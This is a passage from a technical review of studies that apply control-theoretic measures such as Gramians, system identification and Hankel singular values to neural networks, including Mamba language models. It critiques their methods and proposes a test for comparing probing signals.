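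In *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, Mai and Clarke (2026) applied InputDSA to echo-state networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the readout. They selected 100 networks with different connection patterns, 20 from each of five structural classes, and trained a controller on each to move a simulated body. The input combined the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward, so the task and the controller determined its amplitude.

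The networks differed widely in performance, with rewards on one task ranging from 221 to 3,010. Mai and Clarke compared the ten best networks with the ten worst and found that the best had similar dynamics even when their connections differed, while the dynamics of the worst varied widely. The structural difference between two networks did not predict the difference in their performance. Each network was trained only once, so some of the differences in reward may be due to chance.

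N4SID failed in this experiment, with distances above a million. Mai and Clarke suspect that it ran into nearly singular matrices because the recurrent weights put the networks close to chaos. The input is another possible cause. The controller computes its actions from the hidden state, so the previous action adds little new information unless the controller also explores at random. If the input is a fixed linear function of the state, u = Kh, the recording determines only the sum A + BK, and no algorithm can separate A from BK.

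They used DMDc instead, which was reasonable because they had recorded the whole hidden state and did not need a subspace step. But DMDc has the same difficulty separating A from B. It also fits one linear model to only the states a network visited. Networks that control the body well probably visit similar states, so their fitted models may agree even if the networks respond differently in other states. The recurrent weights are known here, so comparing the fitted A with exact Jacobians along each run would show how large these errors are.

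### A learned model of a circuit

A method is easier to judge on a system with known properties. Islam and Bhadani trained a neural ODE, a network whose state follows a learned differential equation, to imitate a circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor in series. The training data were 1,500 simulated 10-second runs with random starting states, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a constant 1-volt input.

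They then computed Gramians for the circuit and the network, using finite differences with perturbations of 0.05. The circuit has two states, the current i and the capacitor voltage V, which they extended to the five coordinates i, V, i², iV and V². The eigenvalues of the resulting Gramians agree to within 2%.

| Gramian | System | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | circuit | 5.782, 1.269, 0.348, 0.145, 0.024 |
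| Controllability | neural ODE | 5.815, 1.275, 0.347, 0.145, 0.024 |
| Observability | circuit | 2.659, 0.295, 0.168, 0.022, 0.002 |
| Observability | neural ODE | 2.703, 0.299, 0.169, 0.022, 0.002 |

The agreement on controllability is hard to explain, given the training data. The random starting states show how the circuit evolves on its own, but the voltage was constant, so the data don't show the effect of changing it. A model with the 1 volt built in as a fixed number would fit equally well, and no input could control it. The agreement must therefore depend on something else, such as how the voltage enters the network or the variables that Islam and Bhadani perturbed, which they don't specify. Varying the voltage at random during training would have removed this doubt.

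The input can't move the five coordinates independently, even though five eigenvalues are positive. The last three coordinates are functions of the first two, so at any moment a small perturbation can move the five coordinates only within a plane. The other three eigenvalues are probably positive because this plane turns as the state changes.

A more direct test would use the two original states. With Islam and Bhadani's component values, the circuit's exact Gramians over a long run have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5 (controllability) and about 1.39 and 0.36 (observability). An experimenter could vary the voltage, estimate these four eigenvalues from the neural ODE, and repeat the estimate at several perturbation sizes. The circuit is linear, so any change in the estimates with perturbation size would come from the network's nonlinearity or from rounding.

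### Mamba language models

Mamba models process text with state-space layers whose matrices change with each token. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, measure how strongly the token at step k affects the rest of the run. With the layer's update written as h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + B(t)u(t), their influence score is

‖C(k)B(k)‖ + Σ ‖C(j)A(j)⋯A(k+1)B(k)‖, summed over all later steps j.

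Each term is the size of one generalised Markov parameter, so the score measures the effect of an input on outputs. It does not measure controllability in the strict sense, which concerns only the states that inputs can reach. In the linearised four-unit network, deleting h3 removes a controllable direction but leaves the score of an input pulse at 4. Mabrok and Zafari acknowledge this by calling the score an observability-weighted measure of controllability.

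Their algorithm departs further from the definition because it takes the absolute value of every matrix entry before multiplying. Suppose a token raises two state variables equally, and the output is the difference between them. If both variables decay at the same rate, the token has no effect on the output, but the algorithm still gives it a positive score. The calculation also treats A, B and C as fixed, although in Mamba changing a token changes these matrices too.

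Mabrok and Zafari computed the score for one model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, one of which was trained on a more carefully filtered dataset. They used about ten prompts of each kind. For reasoning prompts, the mean scores were 127, 214 and 292, and the model trained on the more carefully filtered data scored highest. Scores in the last third of the layers were 6 to 11 times those in the first third.

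Their disturbances were edits to the text, such as typos, missing articles, synonyms and changed word order. Typos raised the score of the smallest model by 6.2%, while the edits lowered the score of the model trained on filtered data by 2% to 7%. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the decrease as a sign that this model detects and rejects noise. But the score measures how sensitive a layer is during a given run, not how much the edit changed the output. The average also includes up to 20 new tokens that the models sampled after each prompt, so some of the change may come from different continuations.

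The results for token position are also doubtful. The abstract reports a strong recency bias, but in the results section the earlier tokens have higher scores. An earlier token can affect more outputs, so its score sums more terms, which alone could produce this pattern. Slightly displacing one token's embedding and measuring the change in the outputs would be a better test of influence.

Halloran and colleagues studied an unplanned disturbance, the rounding error from 16-bit arithmetic. To check their theorem that such errors do not grow exponentially within a Mamba block, they compared the accuracy of 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for Mamba and for Pythia, a family of Transformer models trained on the same text.

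| Format | Mamba as trained | Pythia as trained | Mamba after fine-tuning | Pythia after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| bfloat16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

These differences are small, as expected from the theorem. But before fine-tuning, the differences were about the same for a Transformer, which has no recurrent state in which errors could grow. The advantage after fine-tuning is harder to explain, because rounding then also affects the training steps, which the theorem does not cover. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a change in the hidden state affects it only by changing the chosen answer. Displacing the state by a known amount and recording the response at each step would test the theorem directly.

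### Ordinary activity in place of a probing signal

Hamadouche and Hussain compressed feedforward networks with a method that needs only activation covariances and output derivatives, not a probing signal. For the network trained on MNIST, they used hidden states from 2,000 images and derivatives from 256 images. In each layer of 256 units, they kept enough directions to account for 99.99% of the sum of the eigenvalues.

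| Criterion | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reachable | 251 | 249 | 250 | 248 | 998 |
| observable | 218 | 218 | 215 | 10 | 661 |
| both together | 114 | 90 | 63 | 10 | 277 |

The covariance rules out only 26 of the 1,024 directions as unreachable. Most of the reduction comes from combining it with the derivatives.

The count is 10 in the last layer because the network's ten outputs depend linearly on that hidden layer, so only ten directions in it can affect them. For any single image, the same limit applies to small displacements in the earlier layers. The count of 218 is larger because different images have different sensitive directions, and the average over 256 images combines them.

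The total of 277 therefore counts the directions that matter across a whole dataset, which is sensible for designing a smaller network, since that network has to handle every image. On a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the method reduced 4,608 directions to 1,339, and a new network with the reduced widths reached 54.44% accuracy, compared with 54.45% for the original. The figure of 277 is misleading for someone who wants to intervene in a single run, because at most ten directions per layer affect the output to first order.

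The two measures also involve disturbances of different sizes, so a direction may count as reachable because of large differences between images but as observable because of infinitesimal displacements.

### A ground truth for comparing signals

None of these eight studies compares impulses, random sequences and multisines on the same trained network. The linear state-space layers that Chahine and colleagues compress would suit this comparison well, because the correct Gramians can be computed from the layers' weights.

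Chahine and colleagues transform each layer so that its two Gramians become equal and diagonal, then keep the fewest states whose Hankel singular values add up to a chosen share of the total. The frequency response changes by at most twice the sum of the discarded values. For example, reducing the four-unit network's two-state input-output behaviour to one state discards a value of 0.39, so the response, which has a maximum of 4, changes by at most 0.78.

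An experimenter could use such a layer to compare signals as follows:

1. Compute the exact Gramians and subspaces from the trained weights.
2. Drive the layer with repeated impulses, a random two-level sequence and a multisine, using the same number of steps and scaling each signal to produce the same largest state.
3. Estimate the subspaces from each recording and measure their principal angles to the exact ones.
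4. Repeat the comparison with noise added to the outputs and with 16-bit arithmetic.

In some models, each layer consists of many independent systems with one input and one output, so a single model provides many test cases, and its training checkpoints provide more. Chahine and colleagues tracked the Hankel singular values in a layer with eight states through the first 25,000 training steps and found that the values rarely changed order.

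The signals have to enter at the layer's own input. The exact controllability Gramian assumes that all input channels are equally active and independent, whereas the earlier layers of a complete model supply correlated inputs. A signal injected at the start of the model might never excite some directions that are reachable according to the Gramian.

A linear layer also can't show how sensitive each signal is to curvature, and curvature is likely to be the main source of error in a nearly noise-free network. Testing that sensitivity requires a nonlinear network, such as one with tanh units held at a fixed point. The experimenter can compute the exact small-signal subspaces by automatic differentiation, then repeat the comparison at several amplitudes to see which signal's estimate departs from them first.
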